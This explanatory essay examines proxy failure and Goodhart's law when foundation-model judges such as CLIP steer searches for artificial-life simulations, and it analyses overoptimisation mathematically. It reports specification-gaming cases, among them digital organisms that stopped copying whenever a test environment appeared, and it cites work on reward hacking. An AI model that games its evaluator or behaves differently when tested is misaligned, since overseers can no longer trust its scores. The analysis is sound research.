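# Proxy failure when a foundation model's judgement guides the search for simulations

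## Judges, targets and Goodhart's law

Artificial life is the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, mostly computer simulations. Researchers write simple rules for particles, cells or jointed creatures, run them, and look for patterns that resemble living things. It is hard to predict which rules will produce such patterns, so the work has long depended on hunches and trial and error. Some researchers now use a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and used for many tasks, to help with the search. A program tries thousands of settings, the model scores each result, and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones. This works only to the extent that the model's scores match what people want, and the search itself can weaken that match.

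*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such search, for "a caterpillar" in Particle Life, a simulation in which coloured particles move around a plane and attract or repel one another. With six types of particle, 36 numbers set how strongly each type attracts or repels every type, including its own, and six more set the distances at which particles start to repel others. The program picked values for these numbers, scattered the particles at random, ran the simulation for 1,000 steps and drew the final state as a picture. CLIP, a network that places pictures and phrases in one space so that matching ones lie close together, then measured how well the picture matched the words "a caterpillar". In each of 10,000 rounds, the program tried sixteen sets of values and shifted its later choices towards those that had matched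 best.

Here CLIP is the *judge*, and the match it computes is the *score*. The *substrate* is the family of simulations under search, here every setting of those 42 numbers. The *target* is what the people running the search want, whether or not anyone can measure it. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the search selects for a high score. A crude measure of it is the number of candidates tried, which is 160,000 in this search.

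Someone who asks for a caterpillar in a simulation of life presumably wants something that crawls and holds together as it moves, not just a picture of a caterpillar. CLIP's only input was the last frame, so neither movement nor durability could affect the score. Two settings that end in identical pictures get identical scores, even if one made a body that would crawl for another thousand steps and the other made a chance arrangement of particles about to drift apart. The *gap* is the difference between score and target when both are on a common scale, such as the rating a patient observer would give after watching the whole run. *Proxy failure* occurs when a result scores well but misses the target because the search optimised the score.

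The published caterpillar may still be a good one. Kumar and colleagues print its picture, and they later varied the number of particles and found caterpillars only with 1,000 or more. But they measured this with the same CLIP score that the search had maximised, and that score can't show how far it differs from what it is meant to measure. They describe the model's representations as "a proxy for a human's representation".

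### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once someone leans on it "for control purposes". People usually quote Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Strathern's "target" is the number people aim at, which is the score in the terms above.)

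*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) considers someone who wants states of a system with a high value of a goal, G, but can observe only a proxy, M, and so keeps the states whose M passes some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. The paper describes four mechanisms for this, which often occur together.

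The regressional variant can arise from noise alone. Suppose M equals G plus a random error. States with a very high M then tend to have both a high G and a lucky error, so among the winners G is predictably lower than M. If quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate that scores four points above average is on average only two points better. The caterpillar search could have been affected by this. Particle Life starts from a random scatter, and Kumar and colleagues scored each candidate from a single starting state, so part of a winner's score may be due to a lucky start. They report no such failure, and rerunning the winner from new starting states would take little compute and test for it.

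Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest of the four forms of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount a high score in advance. I think both claims hold whenever a noisy score picks the winner, because the discount corrects how good we expect the winner to be but doesn't make the winner any better.

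In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who evolve creatures and programs in computers, includes an example. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks to swim in simulated water. The simulator's simple method for stepping motion forward in time was accurate enough for ordinary movement but tended to accumulate errors when parts moved fast. Evolution produced creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Speed was good evidence of swimming for ordinary bodies, but not for these creatures. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit.

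Peter Krcah's jumping creatures, from the same collection, illustrate the causal variant, in which an action raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Krcah scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Jumping raises the centre of gravity, but so does being tall, and some runs produced static towers that scored well. Krcah then switched to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off, toppled and swung its foot into the air, improving the score nearly tenfold without jumping.

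The causal label fits only loosely here. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for interventions, and they class mistakes about causes as regressional or extremal when someone only selects among existing states. Evolution selects, but it also builds new bodies from the winners, so the search partly created the towers. The distinction is also blurry in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of networks that learn to predict human preferences between texts, gives the example of a judge that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields long but uninformative answers, and according to the study, this should look much like the regressional kind in its data.

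The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with a different goal. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. At every mutation he paused the run, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms were ones that stopped copying when those inputs appeared. After Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms that spread were ones that performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

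The second party in that story is natural selection, which favoured fast copying while Ofria selected against it. No organism intended anything. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same lesson from the wider literature on agents that exploit their rewards: the gap grows with pressure and belongs to the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. A table of attraction strengths in Particle Life has no interests of its own, so the strict adversarial variant does not arise in the caterpillar search. (Machine-learning researchers also call an image "adversarial" when it triggers an error in a network. A search can produce such images with no rival agent anywhere.)

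These stories are good evidence that proxies fail in simulations, but they don't reliably show how often, because the editors chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising. In the cases of Sims, Krcah and Ofria, the score was a hand-written formula or test. A person who watches a tower win a jumping contest knows at once that something is wrong, so a judge with more of that person's knowledge might have prevented the failure.

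### The case for a learned judge

Hand-written scores do worst when the target is something like "interesting", which nobody knows how to define. One old attempt rewards an agent for finding things it cannot yet predict, but random noise is never predictable, so the agent can get stuck watching noise. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, measured this effect on grid puzzles, which are a training task and not an artificial life world. They mixed 24 learnable families of puzzles with 8 families of pure noise. A scheduler that followed prediction error spent half its training on the noise, compared with a quarter under blind choice, and produced a less accurate model (0.338 against 0.376).

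Measures of novelty can also fail, because an agent can satisfy them with endless trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. Even a list of criteria can be too easy to meet. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020) recounts that Hintze presented a simple evolving system in 2019 and claimed it met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution, the endless production of new forms.

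Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, proposed using foundation models to judge which tasks are interesting. They argued that a rich environment contains infinitely many learnable tasks, nearly all of them dull, such as rearranging the silverware into a slightly different pattern. Formulas for picking out the worthwhile ones keep producing pathologies once something optimises them. People can recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and they write constantly about what interests and bores them. A model that has learned from an enormous amount of that writing should have absorbed their sense of what is interesting, so researchers can consult the model instead of inventing another formula.

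They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The task list had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones (mostly repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood) and 1,023 that the agent could not do at all. GPT-3 sorted the interesting tasks from the boring ones using their descriptions, and the training program cut the boring ones to a thousandth of their usual weight. The agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks. It learned 9 when the program chose tasks only by how fast the agent was improving at them, and 3 when the program chose tasks at random.

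That is a real gain in a simulated world, but it barely tests the judge. Zhang and colleagues decided beforehand which tasks counted as interesting, and GPT-3 only had to sort a fixed list. No search was selecting for tasks that GPT-3 would wrongly approve. In a second experiment, in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself. The agent learned 13 of them, while the two baselines learned 2 and 0. But each method used only tasks it had sampled itself, so the count reflects how learnable the tasks were more than how interesting they were.

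The premise about formulas is also a little too strong. Mittal and Gupta reward a model for reducing its error on a fixed, hidden test set and penalise it for any increase. If the error is E₀ at the start and E_T at the end, the rewards add up to E₀ − E_T, so no sequence of actions can earn a positive total unless the model improves on that test. With this signal, their scheduler spent 22 per cent of training on noise and reached an accuracy of 0.387, close to the 0.391 of a scheduler that was told which families were noise. The guarantee fails if the program drops the negative rewards or if the model can memorise the test. It also covers only learning what is in the test set, so someone still has to decide what is worth putting there, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues wanted a foundation model to solve.

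They acknowledge that the model's notion of what is interesting is another proxy for the human one, and they expect that "any model will have pathologies uncovered" once something optimises against it. If a task generator were trained to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting, the model might stop being a good indicator of what humans find interesting. They suggest correcting the model with fresh human ratings as often as necessary.

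Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, repeat the claim that foundation models capture human notions of interestingness. But they define interestingness by the features an observer chooses to learn about, which differ between observers. By that definition, a search with a model as its observer finds what is interesting to the model, and whether people would also find it interesting has to be measured.

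*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how 63 people and a dozen language models rated mathematics problems for interest and difficulty. The models agreed well with people on average ratings. They accounted for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in the human averages, while one half of the people accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other half. But reasoning models tied interest much more closely to difficulty than people did. Difficulty accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in an individual person's interest ratings, and for 90 per cent or more in a reasoning model's. A search that maximised such a model's interest rating would, in all likelihood, become a search for hard problems. Nobody ran that search, and the ratings covered only 18 mathematics problems (eight from school contests, a hand-written variant of each, and two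 controls), so applying this prediction to simulations is a further extrapolation. Still, the result shows how a model can agree with people on an ordinary sample but could diverge from them when a search optimises for its ratings.

### Failures of other kinds

A disagreement between judge and people is not yet proxy failure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, separates a proxy that ranks outputs in the wrong order from the process in which optimisation shifts a system towards outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the true objective. The first can exist with no search at all. Suppose CLIP gave a high caterpillar score to one random smear in 10,000. Someone who used it to sort a hundred pictures would probably never notice. A search through 160,000 candidates could well return the smear as its winner. The judge's error is the same in both cases, and only in the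 second has optimisation sought it out. (The survey's definition requires the true objective to get worse. Proxy failure as defined above is broader, and includes results that improve on the starting point but fall short of the target while scoring well.)

Comparing the judge with people on both random candidates and the winners can show whether the judge was biased from the start or the search exploited its errors. If they disagree much more about the winners, the search is responsible. Without that comparison, the cause of a bad result can be hard to identify. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked, and replaced the visitors with vision-language models (models that take both images and text). The researchers judged the human collection more evocative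 and diverse. When they gave the models up to 1,000 different personalities, their numerical measures of diversity rose and their measure of quality held steady, but nondescript, noisy and "potentially adversarial" images spread through the collection. The models may have favoured noise from the start, or repeated selection may have found images that exploit their errors. The study also evolved pictures, not simulations.

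A search can also fail because the optimiser never raises the score, which leaves the judge untested, or because the substrate cannot express the target. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the substrate was often the cause when their searches failed. The score is low in both cases, so the researcher at least knows that something went wrong, and trying a richer substrate helps to tell them apart. For example, caterpillars appeared once Particle Life had enough particles. Failure is harder to detect when a substrate cannot form a caterpillar but can form something that CLIP scores as one, because the score is then high.

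## How a model's judgement steers a search through simulations

The caterpillar search is one use of Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), a method from Kumar and colleagues. The foundation model judges only a picture of the simulation, so the method works on any simulation that a program can draw, and researchers can move it from one substrate to another with little effort. For the same reason, anything missing from the picture cannot affect the search.

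### From parameters to a score

The researcher first describes every simulation in the substrate by a list of numbers, θ. These numbers can set how the program picks the initial state, computes each state from the previous one, and draws a state as an image. As in the caterpillar search, the program tests each θ by running the simulation for T steps and using CLIP to place the resulting image in CLIP's space of pictures and phrases. The image's position in that space is a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A short formula turns one or more embeddings into a score for the optimiser. CLIP does not change during the search.

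ASAL compares two embeddings by their inner product, which is calculated by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the products. For embeddings of length one, the inner product is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Below, v(θ, T) is the embedding of the image after T steps, w(T) is the embedding of the phrase that the image should match at that step, and a dot stands for the inner product.

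The first objective is a match to a prompt:

maximise over θ: the mean over T of v(θ, T) · w(T)

With a single prompt, T has only one value, the last step. A researcher can also assign different phrases to different moments of the run, and the score is then the average match.

The second objective needs no prompt. Kumar and colleagues call it open-endedness, and it measures novelty against the run's own past:

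minimise over θ: the mean over T of [ the largest v(θ, T) · v(θ, T′) among all earlier steps T′ ]

For each frame, the program finds the most similar earlier frame and records how similar the two are. A low average similarity means the run keeps producing images unlike its earlier ones.

Suppose a run yields three frames with the made-up embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The first frame has no predecessor, so it gets no score. The second has one, and their inner product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The third has an inner product of 0 with the first frame and 0.6 with the second, and only the larger value counts. The average is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. If the run had instead returned to its opening image, the third frame's inner product with the first would have been 1, and the average would have been (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9. The search ranks the run with the lower average higher. Because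 each frame is scored against its most similar predecessor, a run can't do well by alternating between two very different images. A score based on how widely the frames are spread would reward that alternation, and in preliminary experiments a spread-based score gave Kumar and colleagues worse results.

The third objective, which they call illumination, looks for a whole set of simulations that differ from one another:

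minimise over θ₁, …, θₙ: the mean over i and T of [ the largest v(θᵢ, T) · v(θⱼ, T) among all other simulations j ]

The calculation is the same as before, with other simulations in place of earlier frames.

All three formulas assume that distances between embeddings resemble the differences people notice. Kumar and colleagues support this with earlier research on how well image networks match human perception. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin warn in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) that pictures of cellular automata or sparse particles can be unlike anything in an image network's training data, so distances between them may be noisy or may reflect visual details that have little to do with how the system behaves. They did not measure the size of this effect, and they still used such a network to compare simulations because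 comparing pixels seemed worse.

### What the searches found

Kumar and colleagues tried ASAL on Particle Life and four other substrates. In Boids, 128 bird-like objects fly around a plane. The same small neural network steers each one, using the positions and velocities of 16 neighbours. Life-like cellular automata are grids of live and dead cells in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. There are 18 such situations with two possible outcomes each, which gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. Conway's Game of Life is the most famous. Lenia is a continuous version of these automata, in which soft-edged blobs can hold together and glide. In neural cellular automata, a neural network computes each cell's next state.

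The researchers ran single-prompt searches in Lenia, Boids and Particle Life with the same settings as for the caterpillar. From the final images, they concluded that the method works well "from a qualitative perspective". Sakana AI, where several of them work, lists ambitious prompts: "a self-replicating pattern" for Lenia, "collective intelligence" for Boids and "a diverse ecosystem of cells" for Particle Life. It also concedes that finding truly fascinating worlds from text descriptions alone will take more progress.

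For sequences of prompts, Kumar and colleagues used neural cellular automata, which allow a stronger kind of search. The program calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's weights would change the CLIP score, then adjusts all the weights at once to raise it. After a million such steps, a search for "one cell" followed by "two cells" found a rule that produced those images in that order. They write that the rule "inherently enables self-replication".

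The open-endedness experiment used no optimiser because the program could test all 262,144 Life-like rules. It ran each rule from 256 random initial grids for 2,048 steps and computed the novelty score from 32 of those steps. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5 per cent. The highest-ranked rules produced patterns that neither settled down nor turned into noise.

That rank is some evidence for the score, since people have admired the Game of Life for decades and nothing in the formula refers to it. But the top 5 per cent contains about 13,000 rules. Sakana AI says that ASAL found several that are "more open-ended" than the Game of Life. That may be true, but the score may also place thousands of duller rules near or above the Game of Life. We cannot tell from the ranking, because it is based on the score we are trying to check.

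*The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (Yin, 2026) provides a *reference measure*, a measurement that the search never optimised, for the same 262,144 rules. Yin's program ran each rule for 256 steps and flagged it if the number of separate patterns kept rising or if the same pattern turned up at least three times. It flagged 20,152 rules, or 7.69 per cent. The rank correlation between this result and ASAL's novelty score was −0.002, effectively zero, so starting at the top of ASAL's ranking would not help a researcher find patterns that multiply.

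Measured results from artificial life simulations, like this one, are rare on this subject. The novelty score was never meant to detect copying, so this is not a case of proxy failure. Yin's test is also crude. When Yin reran 2,500 of the unflagged rules for twice as long, about two-thirds met the criterion. Errors in the labels push any correlation towards zero, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.

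For the diversity search, the program kept a collection of 8,192 simulations. In each of 100,000 rounds it added 32 mutated copies and then removed the 32 simulations that were most like their neighbours. In Lenia the search produced forms that look like cells and bacteria under a microscope. In Boids it rediscovered flocking and found groups that snake or circle. Finding a known behaviour that the search didn't specify is a good sign, but it provides little evidence about the other simulations in the collection.

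Kumar and colleagues then repeated the diversity search with two replacements for CLIP. One was DINOv2, a network that learned from images without captions and so cannot score how well an image matches a prompt. The other compared raw pixels. CLIP's collections seemed slightly more diverse to them than DINOv2's, and both looked clearly better than the pixel version. The experiment supports using a learned network over pixels, but the agreement between CLIP and DINOv2 is only limited evidence, because both networks received the same drawings and neither could correct for anything the drawings left out. A stricter test would use DINOv2 to measure the diversity of the simulations that CLIP selected. In another comparison, an automaton chosen for novelty in CLIP's embeddings moves further than one chosen for novelty in pixels, but the plot measures that movement in CLIP's embeddings, which favours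 CLIP by construction.

Kumar and colleagues judged by eye whether the images matched the prompts, whether the top automata were lively and which collection was most diverse. They also found that the embedding of one Lenia run stopped changing when the run began to look static, which suggests that CLIP's embeddings track at least some visible changes. Neither their preprint, revised in May 2025, nor the abstract of the version published that year in *Artificial Life* mentions a study in which people rated the results. Both describe the measurements as "human-aligned". For these simulations, that description is based on the researchers' own impressions and on research with other kinds of images.

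### What a picture leaves out

This part describes possible failures that follow from what goes into each score. Kumar and colleagues do not report any of them.

The most obvious omission is movement between frames. "A self-replicating pattern" describes a process, but CLIP scored it from one still image. If a blob divides repeatedly, the run may end in a picture of many similar blobs. A rule that makes many blobs condense out of the starting material at the same time could produce the same picture, and so get the same score, without any replication. Adding a second frame helps only a little, because "one cell" followed by "two cells" also fits a new cell that forms next to an old one. Sakana AI describes the rule found with those two prompts as one that splits a cell in two, so someone presumably watched the frames in between, but those frames did not affect the score.

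The novelty ranking has larger blind spots of this kind. If its 32 frames are evenly spaced, 64 steps pass between one and the next. Meanwhile, one form can develop into another, or it can die out while something unrelated appears elsewhere on the grid. The next frame is new in both cases, so the score does not distinguish forms that build on earlier ones from a series of fresh starts. Someone looking for open-ended evolution presumably wants the former. The sampling can also hide activity, since a pattern that repeats every 2, 4 or 8 steps would appear motionless. In a diversity search, a snapshot of a flock that has circled for a long time may look just like a snapshot of one that is about to scatter. The search would then discard one as a duplicate, possibly the better one.

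As in the caterpillar search, no score depends on anything that happens after the last step, and ASAL's Lenia runs last only 256 steps.

Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, tested durability in Lenia directly, without a foundation model. They trained an agent to keep the total mass on the grid at a set level by adding or removing small patches, and penalized it for each intervention. The solution with the lowest penalty is often a pattern that sustains itself. They then left each final state alone for 5,000 more steps. A state passed if some mass remained and filled less than a tenth of the grid's capacity. They looked at many of the states that passed and found no false positives. A check like this would be easy to add to ASAL's Lenia searches and would catch creatures that dissolve, but it would not test whether a surviving blob resembled a caterpillar.

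A score can also leave out how a simulation behaves from other initial states. This matters most for prompt searches, which run each candidate from only one initial state. Of the 3,117 numbers that describe a Lenia simulation in ASAL, 3,072 specify the starting pattern. The search may therefore find a pattern that turns into the right picture under a rule that would produce nothing of interest from any other start. That may not matter if the goal is one striking creature, but if the goal is a world in which such creatures tend to arise, the simulation fails to meet it despite its high score.

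A single run can be misleading. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues restarted simulations from identical states in Flow-Lenia, a variant of Lenia that conserves mass, and changed only the random events inside the simulator. The resulting runs soon differed about as much as runs under different rules. The effect may not be the same size in ASAL, because Flow-Lenia keeps drawing random numbers as it runs, whereas ASAL is described as having randomness in the initial state. The novelty ranking is much less vulnerable to this problem because it uses 256 initial grids for every rule. A diversity search would count two copies of one rule as two discoveries if they started differently and ended in different pictures.

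CLIP also gets no information about the rule that produced a picture, although artificial life researchers usually want complex structure to emerge from simple local rules. Kumar and colleagues describe the extreme case, a "simulation" whose parameters are the pixels of a video, as useless for studying emergence. Milder versions of this problem could occur in a diversity search. The gallery of Lenia creatures is organised by colour and shape, so a collection could score as diverse because it contained one type of organism in many colours, while two different mechanisms that produced similar blobs would count as near-duplicates. Where the raw state means nothing to a viewer, as in neural cellular automata, ASAL also lets the search adjust how the program draws the state. The score could then rise because the drawing changed, even if the simulation behaved the same way.

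One response is to score the simulation's motion instead of its pictures. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues track individual particles and measure how differently they move from one another in each stretch of time. Their score, Multi-Scale Path Divergence, is high when these differences change over both short and long periods. They tried it on artificial examples with known answers. A blob that split into several moving groups scored highest, while random jitter scored close to zero. A single blob moving as one body also scored close to zero, so a caterpillar crawling steadily across the plane would probably score low.

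Searches with this score beat random settings in nine of ten groups of runs in Flow-Lenia and in all seven in Particle Life++, a version of Particle Life in which particles can change colour. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues measured that success with the same formula that the search had maximised, so it shows that the search worked, but not that people would like the results. They had planned to test whether their simulations were as ecologically rich as those found with neural networks, but could not find a way to measure ecological richness. They make no direct comparison with ASAL, and their preliminary runs towards one were inconclusive. Nobody yet knows which score finds simulations that people would consider more lifelike.

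### Letting a second model write the prompts

ASAL's prompt search stops when it matches the phrase a person gave it. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) introduced ASAL++, which adds a second model that keeps supplying new phrases. A person chooses the first prompt, and ASAL optimises a Lenia simulation to match it. Gemma-3, a small model that accepts video and text, then receives a video of the result and an instruction to propose the next target. The search resumes from the best parameters found so far. Baid and colleagues ran this process from nine starting prompts, ranging from "a microbe" to "a pepperoni pizza", with eight rounds per prompt and 2,000 optimisation steps per round.

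Two variants of the search were tested. In Evolved Supervised Targets (EST), the simulation has to match only the newest prompt. In Evolved Temporal Targets (ETT), a single run has to match every prompt so far, in order, at evenly spaced moments.

To measure novelty, they subtracted each frame's similarity to its nearest earlier frame from 1, so a higher number means more novelty. (The two averages in the worked example, 0.7 and 0.9, become 0.3 and 0.1.)

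| Variant | Mean novelty | Change from first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| EST | 0.052 ± 0.002 | +0.009 ± 0.004 |
| ETT | 0.049 ± 0.002 | +0.002 ± 0.004 |

The first round is ordinary ASAL, so the last column shows what the extra rounds added. Novelty rose for seven of the nine starting prompts under EST and for five under ETT. Baid and colleagues conclude that EST promotes greater novelty and that ETT gives more coherent sequences. However, one starting prompt, "an extraterrestrial life", accounts for about 70 per cent of the difference in average novelty, and without it the two averages differ by only 0.001. The score also measures novelty within a single run, whereas EST's most visible strength is that successive rounds look very different from each other, which the researchers judged by eye. The search did not maximise the novelty score directly, but the score comes from CLIP, which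 was also used to score the prompt matches, so it would miss most of what those matches miss.

Baid and colleagues observed three problems in these runs, whereas they did not observe the failures described in the previous part. First, in some ETT runs the pattern vanished and never came back. Patterns also vanished occasionally under EST, but later rounds tended to revive them. ETT may allow this because its score averages over several prompts, so a run that matches the early ones well and then dies can still score tolerably. But the paper gives no prompt-match scores for the vanished runs, so it is unclear whether the search found an empty grid that scored well or failed to find anything better.

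The second problem was repetition. Starting from "a flower" under ETT, Gemma-3 proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. Baid and colleagues suspect that showing the model its earlier prompts leads it to produce similar ones. Each new prompt also counts for less under ETT, because it is averaged with a growing list. The search can then keep improving its match to "fragment" without producing anything new, and the prompt-match score would not show that it had stalled.

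Gemma-3 also drifted towards biological terms. After "a pepperoni pizza" it suggested "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues conjecture that its training data associates pictures of Lenia with cells and organisms. Their instruction may be partly responsible, since it asks for "interesting lifelike behaviour" and mentions the "open-ended evolution of life". Rerunning the loop without those phrases would help separate the two explanations.

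The repetition and the drift are weaknesses in the second model, but they are not proxy failure in the sense used here, because no search tried thousands of prompts and kept the ones that scored best. Gemma-3 usually wrote one prompt per round, and the loop accepted it. The only strong optimisation was in the search that adjusted Lenia to match the prompt, as scored by CLIP. If a later version also selected prompts for a high novelty score, the loop would be optimising both the prompts and the simulations.

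Several projects use a model's judgement in other ways. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) has the model choose between candidates, usually two at a time, instead of giving an overall score. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) has a model judge evolved creatures. Kumar also worked on the Picbreeder study by Earle and colleagues.

Baid and colleagues also made one small test of optimisation pressure. They raised the number of optimisation steps per round from 2,000 to 4,000 for the prompt "the caterpillar", and the result looked far more like a caterpillar to them. This was a single prompt judged by eye, but optimising the score harder seems to have brought that simulation closer to the target. More generally, they found that longer searches often gave better fits and fewer vanishing patterns.

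## Why more optimisation can separate the score from the target

When Baid and colleagues doubled the length of one search, their caterpillar improved, so more optimisation does not always hurt. Whether it does depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. A simple model treats the score as a sum:

score = target + error

The error is the judge's mistake about a candidate, measured as the gap between score and target. The mathematics of this model applies to simulations as much as to text, but the measurements come only from language models and from simulations with hand-written or random scores, and none comes from a search for artificial life.

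### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose target and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A program draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is the sum of target and error, so its standard deviation is √2. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages about 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Target and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of the winner's score on average, about 2.29.

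Anyone who took the score at face value would expect a candidate twice as good as the one they got. The search was still worth running, because a random candidate has an average target of 0 and even a perfect judge would have found one with a target of only 3.24. With a million candidates, the winner's score rises to about 6.88, split equally between target and error at 3.44 each, so the winner is better even though the gap between score and target has grown by half.

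*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a rule for the case where the target and the error are both normally distributed. The target's share of a high score is its variance divided by the combined variance of target and error, however high the score goes. If all errors followed this rule, a higher score would always mean a better candidate on average. But in the paper's experiments the target eventually fell, so some errors must not have followed it.

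### Errors with heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens with other distributions of error. They select the top-scoring fraction of candidates and shrink that fraction towards zero. Stricter selection stops improving the target in *weak* Goodhart and makes it worse in *strong* Goodhart.

Which of these happens depends on how much more likely a good candidate is than a bad one to get a high score. To score above 5, a good candidate with a target value of 1 needs an error above 4, while a bad candidate with a target value of 0 needs an error above 5. The table gives the good candidate's chance of getting a high score as a multiple of the bad one's.

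| Distribution of the error | Scoring above 2 | Scoring above 5 | Scoring above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 110 | 300 million |
| Exponential: chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law: chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ (x at least 1) | 8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, a candidate almost cannot get a very high score unless its target value is also high. With exponential errors, a good candidate's advantage over a bad one stays the same as the score threshold rises, so raising the threshold stops improving the mix of good and bad candidates. This case is called weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, the advantage fades as the threshold rises, because huge errors are common enough that one more unit of target value hardly affects whether a candidate passes.

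El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the last two cases for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under exponential errors, the average target among the selected candidates reaches a plateau as selection tightens. Under power-law errors, it rises, then drops sharply and returns to its level before selection. This happens in their power-law plot even though the score and the target have a correlation of 0.99999 before selection, so close agreement on an ordinary sample does little to rule out this failure. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that a correlation of 0.99 does not justify keeping fewer than the top 14 per cent of candidates, and that keeping the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The caterpillar search was far more selective, keeping one candidate in 160,000.

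Stronger selection makes the score a better guide to the target when the target has a heavy tail and the judge's errors have a lighter one. The target has a heavy tail if, for example, a substrate contains a few simulations that are vastly more lifelike than the rest.

In the bounded example, heavy-tailed errors make the search useless but don't make the target worse. For selection to make the target worse, the errors have to be related to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the target, but have their heaviest tails where the target is worst. The survivors' average target then falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies related errors more generally. If target and error are jointly normal and the target varies more, the target keeps rising even when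 the two are correlated. In the paper's second example, large errors occur mostly in candidates with a low target, and selection drives the target down to its minimum. The target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the outcome.

That kind of relationship could easily arise in artificial life. If a frozen arrangement of particles can look more like a textbook caterpillar than anything that crawls, CLIP's largest errors occur on simulations with nothing lifelike in them. Nobody has measured the distribution of these errors in any of ASAL's substrates. CLIP's match can't exceed 1, so infinite tails don't arise. In practice, the search's success depends on whether false matches outnumber real successes among the highest scores the substrate can reach.

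### Following the error uphill

The calculations so far treat the error as random, but a learned judge's error usually isn't. The same picture gets the same error every time, and similar pictures tend to get similar errors. A search that builds new candidates from earlier winners can therefore move towards larger errors in the same way that it moves towards better candidates.

Suppose creatures improve as they grow longer, up to a length of 10, and then get worse. The judge learned from creatures with lengths around 5, where longer was always better, so it rewards length. If random creatures have an average length of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the longest of 1,000 measures about 8.2 and the longest of a million about 9.9, so even a million random draws barely reach the point where the judge goes wrong. An evolutionary search instead starts from a creature of length 5, makes sixteen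 mutants per round, scattered around their parent with the same standard deviation, and keeps the longest. Each round adds about 1.8, so the search passes 10 in its third round, after only 48 candidates, and every later round makes the creature worse.

A learned judge is most reliable on inputs like those it learned from, but nothing keeps a search near such inputs. The number of candidates is therefore a crude measure of optimisation pressure, because it doesn't reflect how far the search has moved from them. A search that always steps in the direction that raises the score fastest, such as Kumar and colleagues' search with neural cellular automata, may be even more exposed to the judge's errors, because those errors help to set the direction.

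### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this effect come from the 2022 text experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large judge with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the target. The large judge compared pairs of answers written by a language model. The researchers trained smaller judges on those comparisons, optimised answers against the smaller judges, and measured how the large judge's score changed.

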